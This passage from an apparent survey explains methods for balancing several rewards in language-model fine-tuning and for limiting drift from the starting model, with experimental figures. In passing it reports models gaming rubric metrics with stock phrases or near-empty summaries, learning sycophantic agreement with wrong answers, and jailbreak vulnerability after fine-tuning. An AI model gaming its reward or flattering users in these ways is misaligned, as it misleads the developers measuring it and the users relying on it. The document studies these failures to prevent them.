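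The other two rewards caused most of this loss, at least in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base. When Lu and Jiang trained that model for accuracy alone, it finished with an accuracy of 0.535, compared with 0.359 when they trained it for all three objectives. Adding a missing property to the reward can thus reduce the improvement from the original reward.

To explain why models differ, Lu and Jiang prove that training on the combined score converges under certain conditions, which are easier to meet when the model already gives the best response a high probability. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that doesn't meet them may still train well. The proof also applies to the combined score, which can converge while one of its parts falls.

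### Raising a weight when the covariance is low

The tenth method, COVER, turns the covariance law into a controller. It repeats four steps during training:

1. For each prompt, compute the covariance between each property's score and the strength with which the update favours or disfavours each response.
2. Average this over the prompts in the batch, then smooth it over recent batches.
3. Subtract the result from a target. If the covariance is already above the target, the shortfall is zero.
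4. Multiply the property's weight by e raised to the power of the shortfall times a step size.

If the target is 0.20, the smoothed covariance is 0.12 and the step size is 0.5, the weight grows by about 4%. COVER never lowers a weight, though a property's share of the total weight shrinks when other weights grow.

On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, setting a covariance target of 0.40 for accuracy reduced accuracy's drop from its peak to 0.101, compared with 0.149 under fixed weights, and raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435. But conciseness ended at 0.859 instead of 0.959. The covariance for accuracy usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16 and never reached the target, so COVER raised accuracy's weight at every step until it made up 74% of the total. With a target of 0.15, which the covariance could sometimes reach, the drop was 0.165, no better than with fixed weights. The benefit seems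 to come mainly from steadily shifting weight to accuracy, and less from reacting to warning signs in the covariance.

COVER also helped with code. The share of programs that passed their tests fell by 0.090 instead of 0.141, again with some loss of conciseness. On grade-school mathematics, where all the objectives were already improving, it finished within 0.02 of the fixed weighted sum or did better on every objective. It did not prevent the collapse of coverage in summaries. With a 7-billion-parameter model, only one of the targets Lu and Jiang tried both reliably reduced the drop in accuracy and ended above the fixed weighted sum.

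### Normalising each reward separately

Standard GRPO adds the rewards together and then normalises the total within each group of responses, so a reward with a wide range dominates one with a narrow range. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead normalises each reward within the group, adds the results, and then rescales the totals across the whole batch.

Consider four summaries of one report. The reward is the number of main points plus 1 if the summary is brief.

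| Summary | Main points | Brief | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | No | +0.98 | +0.42 |
| B | 8 | No | +0.98 | +0.42 |
| C | 4 | Yes | −0.70 | +0.73 |
| D | 4 | No | −1.26 | −1.58 |

Training discourages summary C, the only brief one, when the developer adds the rewards before normalising them, but gives it the highest advantage of the four when the developer normalises them first. Normalising first protects brevity, but perhaps too strongly, since C has only half as many main points as A and B. If a judge had marked C as brief by mistake, training would strongly reinforce the error.

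Normalising each property separately removes the effect of a narrow range. In the graded-brevity example, this brings the weight at which brevity stops falling back down from 0.67 to 0.29. But a property can still fall if it conflicts with enough of the others. With equal weights, a normalised property has a negative covariance with the total whenever its correlations with the other properties add up to less than −1, as four correlations of −0.3 do.

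Liu and colleagues trained three models on competition mathematics, using GRPO and GDPO separately. The reward gave one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Both methods made responses much shorter, but all three models ended up less accurate on the AIME exam than they started. The drop was smaller with GDPO. Accuracy fell even though correctness had the same weight as length, because the length limit was much easier to meet and the models learned it first.

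Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often DeepSeek-R1-7B exceeded the limit. It worked better to give the length reward only to responses whose answers were also correct.

| Training of DeepSeek-R1-7B | AIME accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
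| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The exam has only 30 problems, so the gain over the starting model could be due to chance. The condition also suits a property that has no value without correctness, but it would work badly for frankness about uncertainty, which matters most when the answer is wrong.

### Balancing the parts of a rubric

A rubric may contain dozens of criteria, and normalising each one separately would give a trivial criterion as much influence as a vital one. FRDA, which Xia and colleagues developed to limit the gap between the parts of a rubric that improve and the parts that get worse, therefore normalises scores by group. A language model first assigns each criterion to a group, such as factual reliability or communication style. During training, FRDA computes the weighted share of criteria met in each group, normalises that share across the responses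 to the same prompt, and averages the results, giving each group equal weight. It skips groups that the prompt's rubric doesn't cover.

Xia and colleagues compared FRDA with the ordinary rubric reward and with the method from *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which ignores a random part of each rubric at every training step. The scores below are for Qwen3-4B, averaged over the last third of training. ResearchQA grades answers to research questions against rubrics.

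| Reward | Arena-Hard (chat) | ResearchQA | GPQA Diamond (science) | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.75 | 60.65 | 36.36 | 34.59 |
| Ordinary rubric | 67.41 | 79.56 | 40.71 | 53.76 |
| Rubric dropout, 30% | 68.68 | 81.76 | 43.94 | 55.54 |
| Rubric dropout, 50% | 69.54 | 81.41 | 44.95 | 55.33 |
| FRDA | 72.46 | 83.16 | 49.70 | 55.68 |

FRDA scored highest on all four benchmarks, but its lead on HealthBench was negligible. The medical rubrics already spread their weight more evenly across the groups, so FRDA had less to correct. ResearchQA and HealthBench also grade with rubrics, so they may miss the same properties as the reward.

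The gain depended on normalising the groups as well as weighting them equally. When Xia and colleagues averaged the groups without normalising them, the Arena-Hard score was 64.76, lower than with the ordinary rubric, because the groups with the widest range of scores dominated the average. In the last third of training, FRDA's responses were shorter than those under the ordinary reward at every checkpoint, but they still grew by 37%, almost as much as under the ordinary reward.

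Rubric dropout randomly leaves some criteria out of the reward for each prompt. Without it, a model can learn a stock phrase or layout that satisfies a criterion such as "well-organised" on every prompt. If that criterion is missing half the time, the trick raises the reward less reliably. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Yang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B. When they trained on science rubrics without dropout, a stronger judge's score on ResearchQA fell 21.5 points from its peak, compared with 16.4 points when half of the criteria were dropped. On medical rubrics the benefit was smaller, about 2 points in the last third of training.

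Dropout is less effective when several criteria in a rubric repeat the same requirement. If three criteria all require clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of removal, the requirement disappears from the reward only 12.5% of the time. Keeping or dropping the three together raises this to 50%, and Yang and colleagues found that this version improved the stronger judge's scores further. They also tested giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differ most, but this did slightly worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

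The researchers calculate that dropout leaves the average advantage unchanged before normalisation, apart from its scale, and adds noise that is largest for responses whose advantage comes from a single criterion. Dropout can discourage narrow tricks, but because it adds no property to the rubric, it adds no reward for being brief or frank.

### Holding a property above a floor

Instead of choosing a weight for brevity, a developer can decide how much brevity is enough. Training then maximises completeness subject to the condition that, say, at least 50% of summaries are brief. The usual way to enforce this is with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight that changes during training:

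new weight = old weight + step size × (floor − current score)

The weight never goes below zero. If 40% of summaries are brief and the step size is 0.5, the weight rises by 0.05 at each update. Once 60% are brief, the weight falls by the same amount, so training stops rewarding more brevity than the developer asked for.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) applied this idea in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They evaluated the replies with an average of other text metrics instead of human ratings. This score rose at first as either reward increased, then fell, so they set each reward's threshold at the point where the score started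 to fall. The two most successful methods kept the rewards at or above these thresholds while holding the model as close as possible to its starting point. Both scored higher than PPO with fixed reward weights.

Finding the thresholds took ten training runs and repeated access to the evaluation score, and setting them 10% too high or too low made the results worse. To avoid the repeated runs, Moskovitz and colleagues searched for thresholds within a single, longer run. A developer who only wants to prevent a regression can more simply set the floor at the starting model's score, perhaps minus a small tolerance.

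More recent work adapts constraints to GRPO, where normalisation can weaken the multipliers. If the developer adds the rewards before normalising, a property's real influence is its multiplier times the standard deviation of its scores, divided by the standard deviation of the total. Raising the multiplier can then have little effect if the property hardly varies within a group. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, therefore normalise each part separately, as GDPO does, before applying the multipliers.

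They trained Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics with short answers as the main reward and correctness as one of the constraints. At 1.5 billion parameters, their method reached 71.2% accuracy and GDPO reached 62.9%, with responses of about the same length. At 7 billion parameters the gap was larger, 88.7% against 76.8%, but their method's responses were twice as long as GDPO's, so part of that gain came from trading brevity for accuracy.

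Setting a minimum in the training objective does not guarantee that the model will meet it. In a driving simulation, Girgis and colleagues required a model to stay within the drivable area in 99% of cases. On real driving scenes, compliance rose from 78.9% to 92.8%, and the score for progress along the route fell from 0.836 to 0.796. One of the nine methods Lu and Jiang tested used Lagrange multipliers, and its accuracy fell at least 0.10 from its peak on both Qwen2.5 models.

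### Separating accuracy from confidence

Some conflicts disappear if each reward applies to a different part of the response. In DCPO, the method Ma and colleagues designed to improve calibration, the model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a number for its confidence. DCPO applies the correctness reward only to the tokens before the marker and the confidence reward only to those after it.

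The confidence reward is the negative of the distance between the model's stated confidence and a target. The target combines the accuracy of the whole group of answers with the correctness of the individual answer. If six of eight answers are correct and the two parts count equally, the target is 0.875 for a correct answer and 0.375 for an incorrect one. Including the group's accuracy makes the target less erratic, and including the individual result encourages the model to distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

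Across five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B reached 60.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.128 with DCPO. An earlier method that combines correctness and calibration in a single reward had a similar calibration error (0.139) but only 56.5% accuracy. When Ma and colleagues removed DCPO's separation of correctness and calibration, accuracy fell to 57.3% and calibration error rose to 0.258. GRPO reached 60.4% accuracy, or 57.4% when the model also had to state its confidence, with a calibration error of 0.372.

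However, the distance-based reward can encourage overconfidence. Suppose 75% of a model's answers are correct, but it can't distinguish them from the incorrect ones. Its stated confidence should be 0.75, but 0.875, the more common of the two targets, gets the highest average reward. Penalising the square of the distance would instead give 0.75 the highest average reward.

The separation also depends on confidence having its own tokens. A summary's brevity depends on all of its words, and phrases like "in a small sample" occur inside the sentences that state the main points, so a developer can't assign those tokens to just one reward. A calibrated number at the end also doesn't ensure that the text before it sounds appropriately uncertain.

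### Penalising unnecessary and incorrect content

Two extra criteria barely changed the medical model because they counted for so little of a long rubric. Ryu and colleagues had more success with FORK, a reward that gives the quality of what a response includes about as much influence as its coverage of the rubric. FORK first splits the response into units of roughly one sentence. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which it divides equally among the sentences that help to meet it. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold set by a judge model. The judge also decides whether each sentence is factually correct. *Precision* is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and the simplest form of the reward is

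2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

A response with 90% coverage and 30% precision scores 0.45, while one with 60% of each scores 0.60. A plain average would rate them equally.

| Reward (medical prompts) | Coverage | Precision | Wins against starting model | Length relative to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
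| Overall comparison with starting model | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

FORK kept most of the gain in coverage while improving precision. Its win rate is partly due to the judge's instructions, which emphasise accuracy and brevity much as FORK does. But the model also won 84.8% of comparisons under another research team's instructions. A much simpler reward, in which a judge compares each response with the starting model's, produced nearly the same win rate on these prompts, but less coverage.

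Precision also misses some properties because FORK counts a sentence as necessary only if the rubric calls for it. If no criterion mentions uncertainty, a sentence warning that a study was small lowers the reward. Under the ordinary rubric reward, the same sentence would have had no effect. FORK could therefore harm some left-out properties more than the reward it replaces. Ryu and colleagues report the opposite for safety, which FORK doesn't score directly. The model's safety rating was 1.67 points higher on a seven-point scale than with the rubric-coverage rewards, probably because training on those rewards had added so much unnecessary and incorrect advice.

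### Properties missing from the rubric

All of these methods need a metric for each property. Xia and colleagues' second method, RSDC, is meant to cover the properties nobody listed. It supplements the rubric with an overall score from a model trained on preferences. This score may reflect qualities the rubric's author forgot, such as tact, but it also overlaps with the rubric, so adding it directly would reward the overlap twice.

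RSDC removes the overlap by *whitening*, a procedure that turns correlated scores into uncorrelated ones with equal variance. With a single rubric score a and a preference score b, both normalised and with a correlation of ρ, the new preference score is

(b − ρ × a) / √(1 − ρ²)

The numerator is the part of the preference score that the rubric score doesn't predict, and dividing by the denominator restores its variance to 1. Suppose ρ is 0.6. A response that scores +1 on both gets (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5, since its rubric score already predicts a preference score of 0.6. A response with a rubric score of −1 and a preference score of +0.2 gets (0.2 + 0.6) / 0.8 = 1.0, because its preference score is well above the predicted −0.6.

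When there are several groups of criteria, RSDC processes them in order and subtracts from each group's scores whatever the earlier groups predict. The preference score comes last, so RSDC subtracts its overlap with the groups from the preference score and not from the groups' scores. RSDC then averages all the whitened scores with equal weight.

| Reward | Arena-Hard, last third of training |
|---|---|
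| Ordinary rubric | 67.41 |
| Preference score alone | 77.08 |
| Sum of rubric and preference scores | 78.12 |
| FRDA with the preference score as an extra group | 78.13 |
| RSDC | 79.58 |

Most of the improvement over the rubric comes from the preference score itself. Combining it with the rubric adds about one point, and whitening adds another 1.5.

The remainder contains everything in the preference score that the rubric can't predict with a linear formula, including the preference model's biases, so the higher score doesn't show that the remainder is quality. Suppose that 10% of the variance in the preference score comes from a bias toward lists and the other 90% from real quality. If the rubric explains 60% of the total variance, all of it quality, then bias makes up a quarter of what is left. Whitening scales the remainder up to the same variance as any other component, which also amplifies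 the bias.

Whitening can also reduce biases in the preference model, such as a bias toward longer responses. If longer responses tend to meet more of the rubric's criteria, the rubric score predicts part of that bias, and RSDC subtracts that part. The effect therefore depends on which biases the rubric shares with the preference model.

Arena-Hard can't settle the question, because its judge is also a language model and may favor the same features as the preference model. Xia and colleagues tested RSDC only on chat and with only one preference model. Before training, a developer could check whether the remainder correlates with length, lists, jargon and agreement with the user, the kinds of features that Bharadwaj and colleagues found preference models overrate. Blind ratings by people would be better evidence. A new signal of users' overall approval was among the changes that made OpenAI's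 GPT-4o sycophantic, which is a reason for caution.

### What the extra rewards cost

The methods differ more in the judging they require than in their algorithms. The table omits the work of scoring the chosen properties.

| Method | Extra scoring during training | What the developer must choose |
|---|---|---|
| COVER (Lu and Jiang) | None | A covariance target for each property |
| GDPO (Liu and colleagues) | None | Weights, and which rewards are conditional |
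| FRDA (Xia and colleagues) | None, once a model has sorted the criteria | The groups of criteria |
| Rubric dropout (Yang and colleagues) | None | The share of criteria to drop |
| Constraints (Girgis and colleagues) | None | A floor for each property |
| DCPO (Ma and colleagues) | None | How to mix the two confidence targets |
| FORK (Ryu and colleagues) | Necessity and correctness of every sentence | The balance between precision and coverage |
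| RSDC (Xia and colleagues) | One preference score per response | The groups and the preference model |

Judging gets expensive when each prompt has 16 responses, as in the experiments with FORK and rubric dropout. Yang and colleagues trained with a cheap judge because a stronger one cost 20 times as much, and they used the stronger one only for periodic checks. A cheap judge also makes more mistakes on subtle properties. The judge that Ryu and colleagues chose for training had a correlation of 0.70 with a panel of leading models on whether a sentence was correct, but only 0.53 on whether it was necessary. Because of that weak agreement, they computed necessity from credits instead of asking the judge directly.

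Tuning can take more compute than judging. A fixed weighted sum of five properties has four free weights, and trying just three values for each would take 81 runs. Floors are easier to choose because they are in the property's own units, such as the share of summaries under 150 words. COVER's targets are harder to interpret, since the best target on MATH-500 was far above any covariance the model reached.

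Every added metric also gives the model something new to exploit. In Lu and Jiang's summarisation run, coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as the average summary shrank from 44 tokens to about four. The faithfulness score went up, since four tokens leave little room for a false claim. A minimum length would prevent this failure, but the model might then pad its summaries with safe, empty phrases.

A metric in the reward also stops being an independent check. Once the reward includes word count, the model may learn to score well on that metric without writing more briefly, so the developer needs another measure of brevity outside the reward, such as readers' ratings.

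## Keeping the fine-tuned model close to its starting point

A developer who has no metric for frankness can't reward it, but can limit how much training changes the model's responses overall. That also limits how much less frank the responses can become.

### A limit on every property at once

For any property scored from 0 to 1, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality implies that, on a given prompt,

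change in the average score ≤ √(KL divergence / 2)

The average can't change by more than the total probability that fine-tuning moves between responses, and the inequality limits that total. A divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 0.10, so a model that is brief half the time will still be brief at least 40% of the time. The calculation doesn't use the property's definition, so the limit also covers properties nobody has thought of. At a divergence of 2 or more, the inequality allows a change of 1, so it guarantees nothing.

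The same limit applies to the property the developer wants to improve. The summariser trained at η = 1 diverged from the starting model by about 0.12, which allows a change of at most 24.6 points. Completeness rose by 24.4 points, almost the maximum, and brevity fell by 10.2. If the developer had held the divergence to 0.02, completeness would have risen from 40% to only about 50%, and brevity would have fallen from 50% to 45.8%.

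In both cases, brevity falls by 0.42 points for each point of completeness gained. This is because 25% of complete summaries are brief, compared with 67% of incomplete ones, and training only shifts probability from incomplete summaries to complete ones. A stronger KL penalty makes the shift smaller but doesn't change this ratio.

A model must move further from its starting point if it is to give only responses with a rare combination of properties. If a share s of the starting model's responses are acceptable, a model that gives only acceptable responses has a divergence of at least −ln(s) from the starting model. This minimum is 0.92 when 40% of responses are acceptable and 4.4 when 1.2% are, as with the summariser's four filters.

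In real training runs, the divergence is often too large for the inequality to help, because the divergence of a response is the sum of the divergences at each token. A 500-token response with a divergence of 0.01 at each token has a total divergence of 5. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, estimated divergences above 2 in four of six GRPO runs with small models, yet average accuracy on other tasks fell by at most 1.6 points. In practice, the case for staying close therefore depends mostly on experiments.

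### KL penalties and early stopping

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a KL penalty limits how much a model changes but not the direction of the change. A summariser could diverge by the same small amount whether it added main points or empty phrases.

With a yes-or-no reward, any mix of correct responses gets the maximum score. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty favours the mix closest to the starting model's output. The paper adds that some recent work drops the penalty as too conservative for long reasoning.

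*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) compared two strengths of the penalty with replay, which here means training again on the model's own earlier successes. On coding problems, the stronger penalty preserved most of the model's chance of solving a problem within 64 attempts, but only by sharply limiting its improvement. On mathematics, both penalties limited improvement, and the model still lost more abilities than it did with replay. A penalty tied to the starting model can't protect a skill that the model acquires during training.

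*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the starting model is imperfect, an ordinary KL penalty prevents even the ideal trained model from reaching the best possible accuracy. Its alternative, CoKL, separates the total probability of correct responses from how that probability is divided among them. This could preserve a variety of solutions, but it wouldn't keep the summariser brief, because most of its complete summaries are long.

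Early stopping limits how far the model moves from its starting point without adding a penalty. A developer can decide when to stop by watching held-out metrics, or can end the run when the model's divergence from the starting model reaches a set amount. The second approach needs no metric for the left-out qualities. A lower learning rate can have a similar effect because it makes each change to the weights smaller. Lin and colleagues tested early stopping and penalties on changes to the weights, and found that each method reduced the loss of older skills but also reduced the reward.

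### Mixing in other data

A KL penalty in reinforcement learning normally compares the fine-tuned model with its starting point only on the training prompts. A model trained to summarise research reports can therefore stay close to its starting point on that task while its translations get worse. Developers can include other text in training to protect other abilities.

In 2022, InstructGPT's developers used a method of this kind to recover part of the model's benchmark losses. They added a term to the objective that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text, and found that this worked better than a larger KL penalty. But a sample of pretraining text covers very little of what a model has learned. When Lin and colleagues mixed in up to four times as much pretraining data as preference data, the added data was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining set.

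The original pretraining data is often unavailable, but a model can generate a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the token that marks the beginning of a text, and it produced passages resembling pretraining data. They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Without a penalty, its scores on science and general knowledge fell. A KL penalty computed on the generated text almost eliminated this drop, as did one computed on another model's public pretraining data.

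When Marek and colleagues trained the model to predict the public data directly, instead of using that data for the KL penalty, it forgot more than it did with no protection against forgetting. They suggest that the model then had to learn a second new kind of text, whereas the KL penalty only required its predictions on that text to stay the same.

Researchers found a similar difference when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. They were testing whether training can change one kind of answer without affecting others, so they wanted the harmful behaviour to stay within medicine. To protect the other answers, they had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless responses. When they added these to the training data, the harmful behaviour still spread unless they weighted the examples heavily, and then the model learned less of the intended behaviour. A KL penalty computed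 on the same examples gave a better trade-off than more elaborate methods, but didn't eliminate it.

The choice of examples also matters. The same researchers trained a small model, Gemma-2b-it, on problems about greatest common divisors in which the user's proposed answer was always right. The model learned to agree with wrong answers too. Examples of correcting a user prevented this on divisor problems when they were about divisors, but not when they were about capital cities. The results varied widely between runs, but they suggest that a developer needs some idea of where the damage will appear to choose the right examples.

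Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, report that they can protect a wide range of a model's abilities by recording its next-token predictions on sequences of random tokens before fine-tuning, then penalising changes to those predictions during training. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL models, which take images and text, on one kind of task at a time. Without this penalty, average scores on other benchmarks barely moved, but accuracy at counting objects fell by as much as 67% of its original value while other scores rose. With it, the largest loss on any benchmark was 9.1% across three tasks and three model sizes. With every alternative they tried, including GRPO with a KL penalty, the score on at least one benchmark fell by 36% or more.

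Random text can work because the model processes it with the same weights it uses for everything else. But Kumar and colleagues also prove that random text can't prevent interference with abilities close to the trained task. It is therefore a promising way to preserve a summariser's ability to translate, but probably wouldn't do much to keep its summaries brief.

### Averaging the weights

A developer can also move a model back toward its starting point after training. Weight averaging replaces each weight with

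(1 − α) × weight before training + α × weight after training

where α is between 0 and 1. It takes no further training, so a developer can try many values of α cheaply.

Drawing half of the summaries from the summariser before training and half from the version trained at η = 1 would make 52.2% complete and 44.9% brief. That loses 0.42 points of brevity for each point of completeness gained, the same as using the trained version alone. Averaging the two models' weights can give a better or worse trade-off, because a model's outputs don't change in proportion to its weights.

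In 2023, Lin and colleagues found that, for a given reward, averaging preserved more of OpenLLaMA-3B's older skills than nearly all the other methods they tried, including early stopping and distillation, which penalises changes in the model's outputs. It also beat replay of pretraining text on two of three benchmarks. They suggest that the two models rely on partly different features of the text and that the average can use both. Averaging only the lower layers improved both the reward and the older skills, so they developed a version that chooses a separate α for each group of layers.

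Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared the calibration of open models before and after their developers' instruction tuning. On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3-12B's calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.53, while its accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. Calibration also worsened in the other six models they tested.

Averaging repaired much of the damage. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, an averaged Llama-3.1-8B with 90% of the weight on the tuned model had a calibration error of 0.074 and an accuracy of 51.0%, compared with 0.198 and 50.7% for the tuned model alone. For each of the two largest Gemma models, the best average was more than 4 points more accurate on MMLU-Pro than the tuned version. Choosing the best average after seeing the scores exaggerates such gains, but the improvement in calibration is too large to be explained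 by that alone.

Averaging also brings back the starting model's faults. Hu and colleagues found that models followed instructions less well and produced more toxic text as the average moved toward the untuned version. Other methods sometimes work better than averaging. Kumar and colleagues' method reached at least 80% accuracy on a navigation task while keeping accuracy at counting objects above 70%, which no average of the two models' weights achieved.

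### Learning from the model's own responses

Reinforcement learning often keeps a model close to its starting point even without a penalty for moving away, because it only makes some of the model's own responses more likely than others. In contrast, a model trained to imitate outside text, such as summaries by professional editors, also picks up the editors' style, even if its own style would have worked just as well.

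In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two kinds of training on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task. The versions trained with GRPO, without a KL penalty, kept nearly all of their earlier abilities, while those trained by imitation lost a substantial part of them.

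To find the cause, the researchers used a small image model that took little computing power to train. Given a handwritten digit, the model had to name any even digit if it was even and any odd digit if it was odd, so many sets of labels were equally correct. The divergence from the starting model on this new task explained 96% of the variation in how much the model forgot about recognising clothes. In the language models, divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. When the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the starting model's predictions, imitation caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

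They also tested whether GRPO causes less forgetting because it learns from wrong answers as well as correct ones. On the science questions, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers, sampled afresh at every step, caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that also used wrong answers, but took all of its answers from other sources, caused about as much forgetting as ordinary imitation.

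Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison. The imitation data came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and was filtered for correctness. The figures below are changes in percentage points, and a negative loss means that performance on other tasks improved.

| Model and training task | Gain from imitation | Loss on other tasks | Gain from GRPO | Loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
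| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Training on arithmetic by imitation also made the Llama model worse at ordinary conversation. Its win rate against GPT-4 on a chat benchmark fell from 41.6% to 0.0%, whereas after arithmetic training with GRPO it was 42.0%. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

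With filtered supervised training, how much the model forgot depended on when it wrote its samples. Training on correct responses that the starting model had written caused heavy forgetting. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new samples at the start of each pass, most of the forgetting disappeared. Developers who use filtered training can therefore reduce the damage by resampling before each pass.

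Divergence explains only part of the forgetting. Across the runs by Chen and colleagues, the correlation between the two was only 0.52. In one pair of runs, training on the model's own filtered responses produced a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points, while imitating the larger model produced a larger divergence, 9.2, but a smaller drop, 11.9 points. In a simplified simulation, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

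Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, dispute that on-policy sampling is what reduces forgetting. They trained small student models to match a larger teacher's token probabilities and changed only whether the student or the teacher wrote the responses. The average score on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower of two learning rates, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times higher. The source of the responses mattered much less, and the teacher's responses usually caused slightly less forgetting than the student's own.

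This comparison is better controlled, but it covers a narrower question. Each teacher came from the same model family as its student, so its text was probably closer to what the student would write than most outside data is. The student also received the teacher's full set of probabilities at every token, whereas ordinary imitation gives it only one correct token. A developer who has to imitate outside text should at least try a lower learning rate. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, this reduced forgetting, but the model also learned less of the new task.

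### Fluency in Norwegian

Fluency, for example, can survive on-policy training even when the reward leaves it out. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) wanted a Norwegian assistant but had no instruction data written by native speakers. They started with a model trained on a large amount of Norwegian text. They trained one version to imitate responses machine-translated from English. They trained another by reinforcement learning on its own responses, which a judge model scored on qualities such as correctness and safety but not fluency.

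Five native speakers compared the results on 100 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, the reinforcement-learning version beat the imitation version on fluency in 67.5% of comparisons and the judge model's own Norwegian in 91.8%. Across eight judges, the judge's fluency had almost no correlation with the fluency of the model it trained (0.067).

The covariance law helps explain this. Nearly all of the model's samples were already fluent, so the reward had little variation in fluency to act on. The translated responses, by contrast, contained the unnatural phrasing typical of translations, so the comparison doesn't show that imitating good Norwegian would do harm. The reinforcement learning also included a KL penalty, and Samuel and colleagues didn't test how much it contributed.

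On-policy training does much less to protect properties that vary with the reward. The medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on rubrics also learned from its own responses, and its answers nearly tripled in length.

### Six objectives, safety and persona

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, tested whether the choice of training objective affects safety when the training data is harmless. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six ways on mathematics, engineering, legal and cybersecurity questions:

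- ordinary supervised fine-tuning
- supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty
- DPO, with unsafe responses among the rejected ones
- ORPO, with pairs of safe and unsafe responses
- conditional fine-tuning, which adds a label such as "safe" to each prompt
- inoculation prompting, which adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts so that the model associates the behaviour with the request

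They measured the success rates of five kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and how often the model endorsed statements typical of narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness.

The objectives differed little after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training. By 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, the model endorsed more of the statements after supervised fine-tuning, DPO or inoculation prompting, but its endorsements did not change by a statistically significant amount with the KL penalty or ORPO. The KL result is better evidence that staying close to the starting model helps, because ORPO's training pairs included safety directly.

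The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty limits vulnerability, and it did slow the rise in one well-known jailbreak's success rate. But averaged over all five jailbreaks and all amounts of mathematics training, the success rate was 11.5% with the KL penalty and 8.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. On the other three subjects, the success rates for all six training objectives were within about two points of one another, roughly the margin of error. The KL penalty also reduced what the model learned, so the persona may have stayed stable partly because the model learned less.

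### When staying close is not enough

Keeping a fine-tuned model close to its starting point preserves the starting model's weaknesses as well as its strengths. If only 10% of the starting model's summaries are frank, a constraint that prevents any change will keep the share at 10%. Reinforcement learning kept the Norwegian model fluent because earlier training on Norwegian text had already made it fluent. If the starting model lacks a property, the developer has to teach the model that property, which means moving it away from its starting point.

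A rare behavior can also change greatly in relative terms while the divergence stays small. The share of frank summaries can fall from 10% to about 4.6% with a divergence of 0.02, and to zero with a divergence of 0.105. In ChatGPT, the rate of goblin mentions rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. If a model started with goblins in one response per thousand, the divergence from the same rise could be as low as 0.001, and no ordinary KL penalty would prevent it.

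Averaging the divergence over many prompts can also hide a large change on a few of them. If the divergence is 2 on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest, the average is 0.02, but the model's behaviour could change completely on the affected prompts, which might include those where a patient describes an emergency.

Finally, a model may have too little capacity to learn something new without forgetting some of what it knew. Marek and colleagues trained a very small model on English until it could absorb little more, then fine-tuned it on Spanish. With a weak KL penalty it learned Spanish but forgot much of its English, and with a strong one it never reached the target for Spanish. Larger models with the same initial performance forgot less.

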